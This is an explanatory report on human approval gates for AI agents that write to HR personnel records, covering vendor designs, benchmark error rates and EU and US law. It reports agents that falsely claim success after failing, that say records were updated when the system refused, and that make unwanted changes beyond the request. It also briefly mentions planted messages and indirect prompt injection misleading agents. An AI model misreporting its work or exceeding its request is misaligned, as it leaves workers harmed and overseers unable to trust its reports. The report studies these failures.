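# Human approval before AI writes to personnel records: design options and their costs

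## What it means for an AI to write to a personnel record

Employers keep staff data in an HR system, which they treat as the authoritative record of who works for them, in which job and at what pay. For a long time, people changed that data by filling in forms, or ordinary programs did so by following fixed rules. HR software vendors now also offer AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling other software, and some of these agents can change the data themselves. One way to control them is to require human approval, so that the agent proposes a change and the data stays the same until an authorised person accepts it. People who build and sell these systems disagree about how many changes need approval.

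A worker's personnel record is everything the employer holds about that worker. Workday (2026), which sells HR and finance software to more than 11,500 organisations, lists in its administrator guide what an agent can look up about a worker. The list includes base pay, bonuses, stock grants, the bank accounts that receive the salary, tax elections, health plans, dependants (with their dates of birth and whether they use tobacco), hours worked, time off, goals, performance ratings, feedback from colleagues, skills and education. A change to one entry can affect others. When Workday (2026) launched its AI platform, Sana, in March, one of its sample requests was to update a home address and show how the move affects the employee's tax forms and benefits.

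The language model inside an agent interprets a request and picks the next step, but it cannot access the database directly. It uses what Workday calls tools, each a wrapper around one of the interfaces that other programs already use to exchange data with the HR system. What an agent can do to a record therefore depends on which tools someone has given it and whose permissions apply. Workday's agents can run in "delegate" mode, where the agent acts for a particular person and the system checks that person's permissions. They can also run in "ambient" mode, where the agent acts as itself with its own permissions, usually on a schedule or a trigger, and there may be no user present.

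An AI can read a personnel record, propose a change to it or write to it, and Workday builds separate tools for each. Writing means adding, changing or deleting data in the record. One Workday tool fetches a worker's personal details through an interface that cannot change them. Another suggests to a manager which template to use for moving someone into a new job, but the manager still has to start and submit the move. A third writes to the record by changing the worker's home address and personal phone number.

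Some tools fall between proposing and writing. Workday's tool for changing marital status takes the worker through three steps (initiation, draft and submission), after which the change may wait in an approval workflow. While it waits, it is a pending change, a stored proposal with no effect on the record. An approval gate is the step that holds the change back, and the approver is the person whose acceptance releases it. The chat window does not reliably show what has happened to a change. Workday warns that when someone asks its self-service agent to act as a colleague's delegate, the action may at first look successful in the chat even though the HR system has not created a request.

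### Where a value comes from

Two writes to the same field can deserve very different amounts of suspicion, depending on where the value came from.

In the simplest case, the agent records a value that the worker supplied. For example, an employee who has moved house types the new address into the chat and asks the agent to record it. The employee is the best source for the address and can easily see whether the agent recorded it correctly.

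An agent can also copy a value from a document, such as the start date from a signed employment contract. Workday (2026) describes the same operation in finance, where its Accounting Agent extracts the key details once a customer signs a contract. The agent may copy a value incorrectly, but a checker can compare the entry with the contract.

Other values are calculated by a fixed rule. If a worker is entitled to 25 days of leave and has taken 9, the balance is 16, and anyone who applies the rule to the same inputs will get the same answer. Fixed rules can also fill in missing information. If a manager asks Workday's agent for a payroll entry that depends on the worker's job, and the worker has several jobs but the manager hasn't named one, the agent uses the worker's primary position. The manager may have meant a different job, but the agent's choice is predictable.

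An AI may also write inferred content, which is a value or statement that it concluded from other material and that nobody supplied as such. For example, an agent might read a year of project messages and a manager's comments, then write in the review that the worker struggles to meet deadlines. A checker can't verify that sentence against a contract or by rerunning a formula, and has to go back to the material and make the judgement again. Workday (2025) has already announced a Performance Agent that analyses performance data from several business applications to streamline reviews and recommend actions.

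Sorting writes this way is difficult because a language model also interprets the worker's own words. One sample prompt in Workday's guide asks the agent to submit a time-off request for the week of Labor Day, which the agent has to turn into dates. The same guide gives, as an example of a mistake, the agent taking today for Monday when it is Tuesday. So the dates in the record are partly inferred, even though the worker would reasonably say they had supplied them. An employer who wants to exempt worker-supplied values from further checking should therefore make sure the worker sees the exact value that will go into the record.

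### Agents that already write

ServiceNow's *Using agentic workflows in Now Assist for HRSD* (2025), the documentation for a product that handles staff requests, describes an "Employee details updater AI agent". Through a connection to other software, the agent updates a worker's email address, postal address, phone number, blood type and date of birth. Unlike a phone number, a date of birth in a record should change only to correct an earlier mistake.

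Some of ServiceNow's agents and workflows are turned on by default, but to have a workflow run unattended, a customer must duplicate it, activate the copy and every agent in it, and switch on its trigger. The same catalogue includes an agent that predicts which HR service should handle an incoming case and can justify its prediction. This prediction is also an inference, but it describes a case rather than a person, and a wrong one sends a request to the wrong team.

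One vendor's AI agent can write to another vendor's HR system. In 2025, Microsoft described an Employee Self-Service Agent that updates phone numbers and home addresses in Workday through a connector Microsoft built. In May 2026, Workday made its own self-service agent available inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, so employees could update personal information or request leave without opening Workday (Workday, 2026).

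Workday's July 2026 guide lists tools that let employees change their addresses, phone numbers, legal and preferred names, and marital status. That autumn, Workday (2026) added descriptions of tools for editing and cancelling absences and changing the hours a person is available to work. A manager can have the agent enter working hours for up to 20 people at once, request payroll earnings or deductions, and start performance reviews for a whole team, but cannot have it change a team member's home address. The manager tools matter more to the question of approval than the address tool does, because the person whose record changes is not in the conversation and cannot correct the agent on the spot.

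Workday says that in all these cases the agent follows the approvals and business rules the customer already has. If an employer requires a second signature on payroll entries, the agent's entries need one too. But where staff can change their own address without sign-off, the agent can also make that change without sign-off, even though a language model now stands between the worker and the field, which was not true of the old form.

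### Approve everything, or choose

Nolan Vale, a practitioner, takes the strict position in *The Security Model I Use When AI Agents Touch Employee Data*, a post on the developer site DEV Community. Vale accepts agents reading employee data if their access is properly limited, but he wants a person to approve every write before it executes, with "No exceptions." He worries that a write based on a wrong inference could end up in a permanent personnel record. His example is an agent that drafts a performance review note and files it in one automated step, a convenience he thinks is not worth the risk. In his sample code, an agent may read or propose, and a proposal becomes a pending change.

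This is one practitioner's rule, and Vale reports no incidents, no error rates and no estimate of how many proposals an approver would face in a day. His post also recommends a product called PrivOS, which runs AI models inside the employer's own network, though he says the approval rule applies wherever the model runs.

The reason he gives is also narrower than the rule. The risk of a wrong inference is a good argument for checking inferred content, but a much weaker one for checking a leave balance that a formula produced. The advantage of the wider rule is that nobody has to sort the writes first, which matters because an inferred value is easily mistaken for a supplied one, as the Labor Day request shows. The drawback is that somebody has to approve many changes that were fine, and Vale does not try to estimate this burden.

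Workday takes the opposite position in its announcement of new agents, which it calls autopilots. The announcement is dated 13 October 2026 on Workday's *PRESS RELEASES* page and 14 October in the edition for India. Customers decide which actions an agent takes alone, which need review and when a person makes the final decision. Workday promises a log of every action, with the information the agent used and the name of whoever approved it.

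Part of the company's case is about how people spend their time. In Hindustan Times' *Everything AI does must have the right guardrails*, Gerrit Kazmaier, its president for product and technology, argued for redesigning whole processes rather than using assistants that make each task 10% better. People would spend their hours reviewing outcomes, making decisions and handling exceptions. An agent that waits for approval at every step would do little to help a customer make that change.

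The other part of the case is that reliability comes from the business process around the language model. Workday's executives do not claim that the model itself is always right. Aneel Bhusri, the chief executive, told ITPro that payroll has to be right every time and that AI is a "probabilistic and reasoning engine", which he wants to add to fixed business processes rather than replace them. On this view, the model suggests what to do, and the process's permissions and approval rules keep the result within bounds. That works well against an agent that tries something it has no right to do. It does much less against a permitted change with a wrong value, such as an incorrect home address, because a permission check establishes who may edit the field but doesn't test whether the new value is true.

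The examples in the October announcement are more cautious than the word "autopilot" suggests. The recruiting agent searches for candidates in the background, but a recruiter must approve any message to them. The payroll agent looks for missing pay data, audits retroactive adjustments, flags what falls outside set limits and drafts messages for the payroll team to review. Workday gives no example of an agent changing a personnel record without human oversight, though customers can choose to allow this in the settings. There is also little experience to judge by, because only the recruiting agent's autopilot functions were available at the time of the announcement, and only to early adopters. Workday planned to give early adopters the payroll agent's autopilot functions in early 2027.

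On the same day, Workday announced an arrangement close to Vale's. *Svenska AI-raketen Sana kopplas till Claude och Copilot*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports that Workday is connecting its agents to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, where the user must confirm every change. Confirmation by the person who made the request is a different safeguard from approval by somebody else. It can catch an agent that misheard, but not a user who asks for a change they should not get or a manager who is sincerely wrong about a team member. Vale's design chooses the approver by worker and field, which leaves open whether workers might approve changes to their own addresses.

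A customer could also follow Vale's rule exactly by setting every write in Workday to require review. The two positions differ on whether the employer should be free to choose anything else.

### How common approval is

The best available figures cover AI agents in general, not HR systems specifically. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association for computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 53% said their organisation let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. When an agent goes beyond its set scope, 38% said the action needs human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said the system blocks it automatically.

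Selective review is therefore common, and only a minority of organisations require approval for nearly everything. This doesn't mean few employers follow Vale's rule, which covers only employee data. An organisation among the 53% could class every write to a personnel record as high-risk and be as strict as he is.

There are reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Respondents could also describe approval rules only for the agents they knew of, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% said they were highly confident in their view of what was running.

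Employees may have built some of the unknown agents themselves. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by the research publisher Clutch. Of these workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and nearly all who tried had succeeded. When asked what company data their agents could reach, 49% named employee or HR information, and 42% said that an agent had deleted or modified something it should not have. Neither figure measures damage to personnel records, because access may be read-only and the affected item may have been something else, such as a slide deck.

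## How wrong entries arise and why they last

To change a personnel record, an agent has to find the right person, choose the right field, enter a value and set the date it takes effect. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. HR software usually rejects impossible values, such as a start date of 31 April, but most wrong entries are possible values that are untrue.

### Kinds of error

An agent can update the wrong person's record. Suppose a company employs two people called Maria Santos, and a manager asks the agent to record Maria's parental leave. If the agent takes the first match and it is the wrong Maria, she has leave she never asked for and the other Maria's leave is missing. HR systems identify people by employee number, so the agent should look up the number before it writes to a record. Agents sometimes skip that step. In *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026)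 examined failed attempts at simulated company work and found agents passing on identifiers they had never verified.

An agent can also put a correct value in the wrong field. If it enters a one-off bonus of $3,000 as an increase in annual base pay, the worker gets the money again every year. Malay and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent attached a suitable help article to the right customer's case but labelled it "resolution", although company policy required "suggested" for any article that an automated search had found.

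The effective date of a change is the date from which it applies, which may differ from the date someone enters it. Suppose a manager emails on 20 March to say that a pay rise starts with the new financial year on 1 April. An agent that uses the date of the email starts the rise twelve days early. People make similar mistakes. Styles and Miller (2026) rechecked their own test of office agents in *WorkBench Revisited* and found that the answer key was off by one day for some questions about the "last N days".

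Sometimes the agent copies accurately from an outdated source. HR might hold a draft contract at $58,000 and a signed one at $61,000, and the agent opens the draft. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test from the automation company Zapier, checks for this error. The agent has to act on an email about a fire drill, but the two newest emails from the facilities team are marked "DRAFT" and "SUPERSEDED", and company policy forbids acting on either.

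Informal messages can mislead an agent even when the official record is available. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) planted false chat messages saying that a support ticket had been reopened, then asked 19 models for the ticket's status. The ticket system still showed it as solved, but 16 of the models reported it as open, in 47 of 57 runs.

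A false inference is a conclusion drawn from accurate material that doesn't support it. One of Styles and Miller's tasks asks the agent to book a meeting with a colleague if he has overdue work. A model counted two items due that day as overdue and booked the meeting. An agent making the same mistake in HR would record a missed training deadline for an employee who still has until midnight.

An agent can also record an opinion as fact. If a manager remarks in a project chat that Tom "seems to have lost interest", the agent drafting Tom's review may write that he has lost interest in his work, leaving out who thought so and how sure they were. Sadon and colleagues' HR tasks include a blunter version, in which the user wants the agent to agree that the company has dismissed someone, although the records contradict this.

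An attacker can also try to steer an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, which Sadon and colleagues call indirect prompt injection.

### Dana's four-day week

Dana works 40 hours a week and earns $5,000 a month. In February her manager emails that she "moves to a four-day week from March", and an agent processes the email.

The email gives the person, the starting month and the number of days, but not the hours, which the HR system needs. The agent assumes that a working day has eight hours, multiplies by four and writes 32 hours a week into Dana's record, effective 1 March. A fixed rule then reduces her $5,000 monthly salary to 32/40 of that amount, so payroll pays her $4,000 in March and again in April. But Dana and her manager had agreed on four ten-hour days, so she is still working 40 hours a week and has been underpaid by $2,000 after two months.

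For this entry, the agent found the right person, field and date, and it used a current email from somebody entitled to ask for the change. The pay formula also worked correctly. The agent's one mistake was to assume an eight-hour day, which nobody had mentioned. The 32 is therefore inferred content, but in the hours field it looks exactly like a number the manager typed.

The guess was also reasonable, since many people who move to a four-day week give up a fifth of their hours and pay. Others fit the same hours into fewer days, as Dana did, and some employers offer a 32-hour week on full pay. The email was consistent with all three arrangements, so a closer reading would not have shown which one applied. The agent needed to ask how many hours Dana would work and whether her pay would change.

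### What "permanent" means in practice

Nolan Vale, who wants a person to approve every write, worries that wrong inferences will end up in a permanent record. Someone in HR can change Dana's recorded hours from 32 to 40 in a minute, so the entry is not literally permanent, but the change would leave much of the error in place.

A wrong value stays in the history after someone corrects it. HR systems keep earlier values because employers need to reconstruct what they paid and why, and are legally required to keep some of these records for years. Someone who reads Dana's history much later may wrongly conclude that Dana worked part-time for two months, unless the correction comes with an explanation.

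The wrong value has also spread to other systems, and payroll has used it twice. If the company's health plan requires 35 hours a week, the benefits system may have ended Dana's cover. A staffing report may count her as four-fifths of a full-time post. HR data has many such connections. In the simulated company that Malay and colleagues built, each HR table has an average of 2.4 links to other tables, more than in any other area. *World of Workflows* (2026), which tests how well models predict changes in a ServiceNow system, warns in its instructions that one action usually produces several recorded changes.

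AI agents can spread wrong entries further. SAP, which sells HR and other business software, describes a network of agents for recruiting, workforce administration, payroll and performance that share context. In such a network, one agent can base its work on another's wrong entry.

Errors can also last in copies that no system keeps up to date. *HR AI Needs a Correction Propagation SLA*, a post on a personal blog, describes a job candidate whose safety certificate is in an older format, which leads an AI screening assistant to report wrongly that the candidate lacks the credential. A recruiter enters the correction at 9:17, and the recruiting system is right by 9:22. At 10:00 the hiring manager still has the uncorrected interview packet he downloaded earlier. A calendar assistant has taken the candidate off an interview slot, a dashboard counts the candidate as screened out, and a chat message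 to the store's leadership repeats the error. The case seems to be an illustration, and the post gives no source for it. Still, the problem is a familiar one, because a downloaded file doesn't change when somebody edits the database it came from.

People also act on wrong entries. Dana's manager might see $1,000 a month of spare budget and promise it to a temporary worker. Dana might miss a rent payment because of the lower pay. Back pay of $2,000 makes up the missing salary, but it doesn't cancel the temp's contract or the landlord's late fee. The harm therefore depends on how long the error stood as well as how large it was.

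Dana can see the $4,000 on her payslip and use her agreed working pattern to prove it wrong. If the agent had instead written in her performance review that she "has stepped back from her role", she might not read that sentence until the review meeting, or at all. Copies of it would also be harder to find than the wrong hours, which a search for the number 32 will find, because a judgment can turn up elsewhere in different words. The blog post gives the example of an AI-written performance summary that becomes a talking point when managers meet to compare ratings.

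The sentence is also much harder to disprove. Dana can show that she works 40 hours, but someone who works 40 hours may still have stepped back in some sense, and the remark is too vague to show which. She would have to argue about her attitude with people who have already read the conclusion.

### How often agents make such errors

The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models. In the relevant ones, agents work in simulated company software, and code compares the final data with the correct result.

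*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* is the most relevant because HR is one of its eight areas. The team, led from ServiceNow's research arm, had experts write 1,150 tasks and the company policies the agent must follow. Database checks test whether the agent reached the goal, kept the links between records intact, obeyed the policies and changed nothing else. A task has 5.3 checks on average, and the agent must pass all of them. When the paper appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of tasks overall and 32.1% of those in HR.

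Newer models do better. Claude Fable 5 led with 51% in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent rerun from July. HR was the hardest area at 26%, though it is unclear from the announcement whether this is the leader's score or an average. By early December, the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, included versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but the top score was still 51.1%.

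A single missed condition fails the whole task, so these results don't mean that half of all entries come out wrong. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks. A task can also fail because the agent left out a step, even if it entered no false value. The tasks are also hard by design. The team threw out the trivial ones, and the longest HR task takes an expert 34 steps, while changing Dana's hours takes one or two.

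Zapier's benchmark shows how much task difficulty matters. Shepard and Salimans tested models on the benchmark, which covers HR and five other business functions, and on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on the simple tasks but 1.5% on the benchmark, where the best model in April 2026 scored 9.9%.

Those low scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmark with a more forgiving score that gives credit for each objective completed without breaking the task's prohibitions. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3% on the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of objectives when violations aren't counted, so an agent may do nearly everything the user asked and still do something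 it shouldn't have.

For an HR department, those unwanted changes matter more than unfinished work, because a request that the agent visibly fails to complete goes back to a person. Styles and Miller report the two separately for 690 office tasks involving email, calendars, customer records, project boards and website statistics. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9%. GPT-4, the best agent of 2024, caused them in 26%. If the newer rate held in HR, an agent handling 1,000 requests a month would make an unwanted change in about 19 of them.

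The results from the simulated office probably would not carry over neatly to real personnel records. The office is small, with 500 emails and 200 customers, and has no HR system. The tasks have been public since 2024, so they may have been in the models' training data, and Styles and Miller call the results optimistic. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. GPT-5.4-mini, which an employer might well choose to save money, caused harmful side effects in 30.3% of tasks.

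Some requests should be refused. Malay and colleagues tested models on 30 tasks that were impossible or against policy, and the best model declined without leaving unwanted changes in only 53.9% of attempts. The sample is small and the models date from early 2026, but such requests are ordinary in HR, where a manager may ask for something the rules don't allow.

### When the agent says it is done

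The benchmarks suggest that an agent's own account of its work is a poor way for an employer to find errors. In Shepard and Salimans' test, the models usually reported success when they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test built on customer records, describes an agent that processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and it had taken the right actions in the right order, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The HR equivalent is an agent that pays a bonus twice but reports only one payment. The 16 systems tested succeeded on between 64% and 84% of the 555 tasks. For the four systems where the comparison was made, judging by the reply alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

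A successful trial run is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The leading system in that test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of the tasks. An employer who tries an agent once on a sample of requests may therefore see it fail later on some that it handled correctly in the trial.

Sadon and colleagues studied what agents say after a system rejects a change. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The system rejected the correction with an explicit error, but some models still told the clinic that the record had been updated. In one of the two HR tasks, the system similarly refuses to record an employee's authorisation. Across all 41 tasks, 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained a violation, most commonly a false claim about actions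 or records. The four best models had violations in 22 to 24% of their runs.

This 40% also doesn't measure how often entries are wrong. Eon sells the simulation software the test runs on, and every task contains a feature that could mislead an agent. The test also blocked every change, so many of the violations are things the agent said. The agent acted against a stated policy in only 13 of 2,304 runs. The result is most relevant to missing entries. If the agent tells Dana it has corrected her hours when the system has refused the correction, she has no reason to follow up until her next payslip.

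None of these scores covers the entries that are hardest to correct. Code can check whether a field contains 40 but not whether Dana has stepped back from her role, and Shepard and Salimans explicitly exclude tasks whose success depends on free text. Their agents also get a single instruction and can't ask questions, so an agent that stopped to ask Dana's manager about her hours, which was the right thing to do, would score zero.

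### What employers report

Surveys come closer to real workplaces but measure errors much more crudely. Oxford Economics' *The Value of AI 2026* (2026), made with SAP, surveyed 2,600 senior executives in 13 countries. Dobson (2026), in *‘HR is responsible for anything the HR agents do incorrectly’*, reports the Canadian results. Of the organisations already using agents, 48% said that agents had taken incorrect actions, and 44% had seen the same process produce inconsistent outcomes. SAP's *Australia’s AI report card* (2026), which counts pilots as well as full deployments, gives an Australian figure of 49% for incorrect actions.

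The Canadian answers also suggest that poor data is one cause of wrong entries. Of the businesses surveyed, 73% struggled with incomplete or inconsistent data, and only 39% of HR departments counted as ready in this respect. An agent that picks the right document from a tidy test folder may do worse in a department that keeps four versions of the same contract.

This survey comes from SAP, which sells HR software and agents. The Canadian part had 200 respondents, not all of whom use agents. More importantly, the 48% does not measure how often an agent's changes are wrong, because a company whose agent made one mistake in 100,000 changes counts the same as one that finds mistakes every morning. The question also covers agents in every part of the business, not just HR, and the published figure doesn't separate actions that reached a record from those that someone stopped.

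## What the law requires of the entry and the approver

An employer is responsible for a wrong entry in a personnel record whether a clerk or an AI agent made it. Some laws govern how accurate the data has to be, how long the employer must keep it and what rights the worker has over it. Others limit how far an employer may leave decisions about people to a machine, and these can make human approval compulsory. An employer can comply with one group of laws and break the other. A false warning is still an inaccurate record after a manager approves it, and a pay cut may be unlawful if an agent makes it with nobody involved, even when the amount is correct.

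### Accuracy and correction in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to almost everything in an HR system. Article 5 requires the employer to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Accuracy depends on what the employer uses the data for. "Four-day week" is accurate enough for planning who needs a desk on Friday, but calculating pay requires the exact hours. Dana's employer would have to correct her recorded hours from 32 to 40 even if she never complained.

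Article 5 leaves the method to the employer, who must be able to demonstrate compliance. Reasonable steps include requiring approval before the write, running automatic checks, and showing the worker the exact value before it is entered. An employer that lets an agent guess a number used in payroll, without any check, would struggle to argue that it had taken every reasonable step.

Under Article 16, workers can also have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The employer normally has a month to respond. Under Article 18, a worker who disputes an entry can have it restricted while the employer checks it. During that time the employer may store the value but generally may not use it. An HR system therefore needs a way to mark a value as disputed and keep payroll from using it.

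The right to erasure in Article 17 doesn't apply where the law obliges the employer to keep the data, or where the employer needs the data for a legal claim. Dana could have her hours corrected, but the employer would probably keep the history that shows why it paid her $4,000 in March.

Article 19 requires the employer to tell each recipient of the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The employer must also name the recipients if the worker asks. An outside payroll company or a health insurer is a recipient. A manager with an old download probably isn't, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Pankki S* (2023) that employees acting on their employer's instructions are not recipients under the right of access. The manager's copy still falls under the general duty of accuracy. Fines for breaching that duty or workers' data rights can reach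 €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When an opinion counts as personal data

Performance reviews consist largely of opinions. These can be personal data under EU law, although an employer might argue that an opinion can't be accurate or inaccurate. In the leading case, *Nowak* (2017), Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for his marked script. The institute refused to treat it as his personal data, but the EU Court of Justice ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The court applied the law that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of personal data has barely changed.

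An agent's remark that Dana "has stepped back from her role" is therefore her personal data, and she can ask for a copy. Getting it changed is harder. The court did not let exam candidates correct their wrong answers, since a wrong answer accurately shows what the candidate knew on the day. It gave examples of what would be inaccurate, such as mixed-up scripts, missing pages and comments that fail to record what the examiner thought.

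The last example fits AI-written reviews well. If Dana's manager is happy with her work, the agent's sentence misstates the manager's evaluation, and Dana has a good argument for correction without proving anything about her attitude. If the manager reads the sentence and agrees with it, it becomes the manager's own evaluation, and Dana may only be able to add a statement. Approving an inferred opinion therefore has the legal side effect of making it the approver's own. An approver who accepts it unread leaves a record of an evaluation that nobody made. This reading extends *Nowak* beyond its facts, since the examiner in that case was human.

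Inferences can also turn ordinary data into sensitive data. In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (*OT*, C-184/20), the court held in 2022 that publishing a spouse's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation and so needed the stricter protection for sensitive data. By the same reasoning, an agent that records a likely pregnancy or depression based on someone's pattern of absences has probably created health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data except on listed grounds, which do not include a manager's approval.

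### Personnel files in the United States

No general federal law in the US requires private employers to keep accurate personnel files, but federal rules do set how long they must keep personnel records. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, requires private employers with at least 15 employees to keep these records for a year after making the record or taking the action it concerns, whichever is later. If an employer dismisses someone, it must keep that person's records for a year from the dismissal. Once a worker files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. Federal wage rules require employers to keep payroll records for three years, and since October 2025 California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

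These periods limit how an employer can correct an agent's errors. Overwriting a wrong value without saving it could destroy a record the employer had to keep. The federal discrimination rule covers any personnel record "made or kept", which could plausibly include a proposal that an approver rejected.

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person. When information could count against someone, the agency must also collect it from that person as far as practicable. An agent that infers an employee's attitude from other people's messages fits badly with that rule. Employees can request amendments and, if the agency refuses, file a statement of disagreement. The agency must also pass corrections on to outside recipients of the record if it was required to log the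 disclosure. But courts have generally used the Act to correct facts rather than honest judgements, and an employee can win damages only for intentional or wilful breaches.

State law fills some of the gap for private employers, and Massachusetts has one of the more demanding statutes (chapter 149, section 52C of its General Laws). It defines a personnel record as any record that may be used in decisions about a worker's promotion, pay or discipline, wherever the employer keeps it. The employer must notify a worker within 10 days of adding information that may count against them, and must let a worker see the record within five business days of a written request. If they can't agree on a correction, the worker may add a written statement, which the employer must include whenever it sends the disputed information to a third party. Employers with 20 or more employees must keep the complete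 record, without deletions, until three years after the worker leaves.

If an agent adds "struggles to meet deadlines" to a Boston worker's review on 3 June, the employer has until 13 June to notify the worker, even if nobody in HR has read the sentence yet. The statute does not require anyone to approve the entry first, but the employer needs some way to find out that the agent has written something negative, such as an approval gate or an automatic alert.

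The worker can also go to court to remove information that the employer "knew or should have known to be false". If the employer's own tests had shown the agent making such mistakes, a lawyer could argue that the employer should have known. In *Meehan v. Medical Information Technology* (2021), the state's highest court held that an employer can't lawfully dismiss someone merely for using the right to file a rebuttal. Illinois and Connecticut also let workers add their side to the file.

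In California, employees of larger businesses can ask for corrections under the state's consumer privacy law. If the wrong information came from another source, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, requires the business either to tell the employee who the source is or to tell the source about the error. This could help a worker whose agent-written skills profile relied on a training company's faulty list.

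### Can a write be an automated decision?

The GDPR's main rule on human involvement is Article 22. It protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the worker never objects.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a German credit agency's calculation of a loan applicant's score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The bank had refused the loan, and the agency had argued that only the bank made a decision. An employer might similarly argue that an agent only makes entries and that managers make the decisions, but that argument could fail for the same reason.

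Whether Article 22 covers a write to a personnel record depends on the write's consequences. A new phone number has no significant effect, so the Article doesn't apply. But the agent's entry for Dana's hours cut her pay by $1,000 a month without anyone deciding to cut it. In the EU, that write would very likely be an automated decision, or at least the decisive part of one.

Entries that do nothing until somebody reads them are harder to classify. Suppose an agent rates Dana's commitment as low and a panel later turns her down for promotion. If the panel relied heavily on the rating, *SCHUFA* suggests that the rating was already the decision. But the court was partly concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score that another company had calculated. That concern is weaker when one employer controls both the rating and the promotion, so a court might look only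 at whether the panel exercised its own judgement. If the panel simply followed the rating, the employer has a legal problem under either approach.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees often can't refuse freely. Necessity is hard to show for a change that a payroll clerk could approve in a minute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception so that a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Unless that proposal becomes law, the stricter reading is the safe one. An employer relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the worker obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

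A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 call for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023 when it ruled on a challenge by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found this review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

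### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems intended for recruitment, decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. An agent that updates addresses is not on this list, but one that writes judgements into performance reviews very likely is.

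Adding an approver doesn't change a system's high-risk classification. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The Act exempts some narrow uses, such as preparing material for a human assessment or improving work that a person has already finished. The draft's examples include an AI that compiles performance records into a regular report for managers and one that refines a human-drafted promotion evaluation. These exemptions don't apply if the system profiles people. An agent that reads a year of messages and concludes that somebody misses deadlines is probably profiling, so it would remain high-risk.

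Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to design it for human oversight. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Data Protection Report notes that an employer building its own performance-management agent on a general-purpose model can become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties as well.

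Neither article requires a person to approve each output. The Act does have such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, but not for HR systems. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the HR uses on the list. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an HR agent is a significant change. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so Article 22 applies to these agents now.

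### California's two tests

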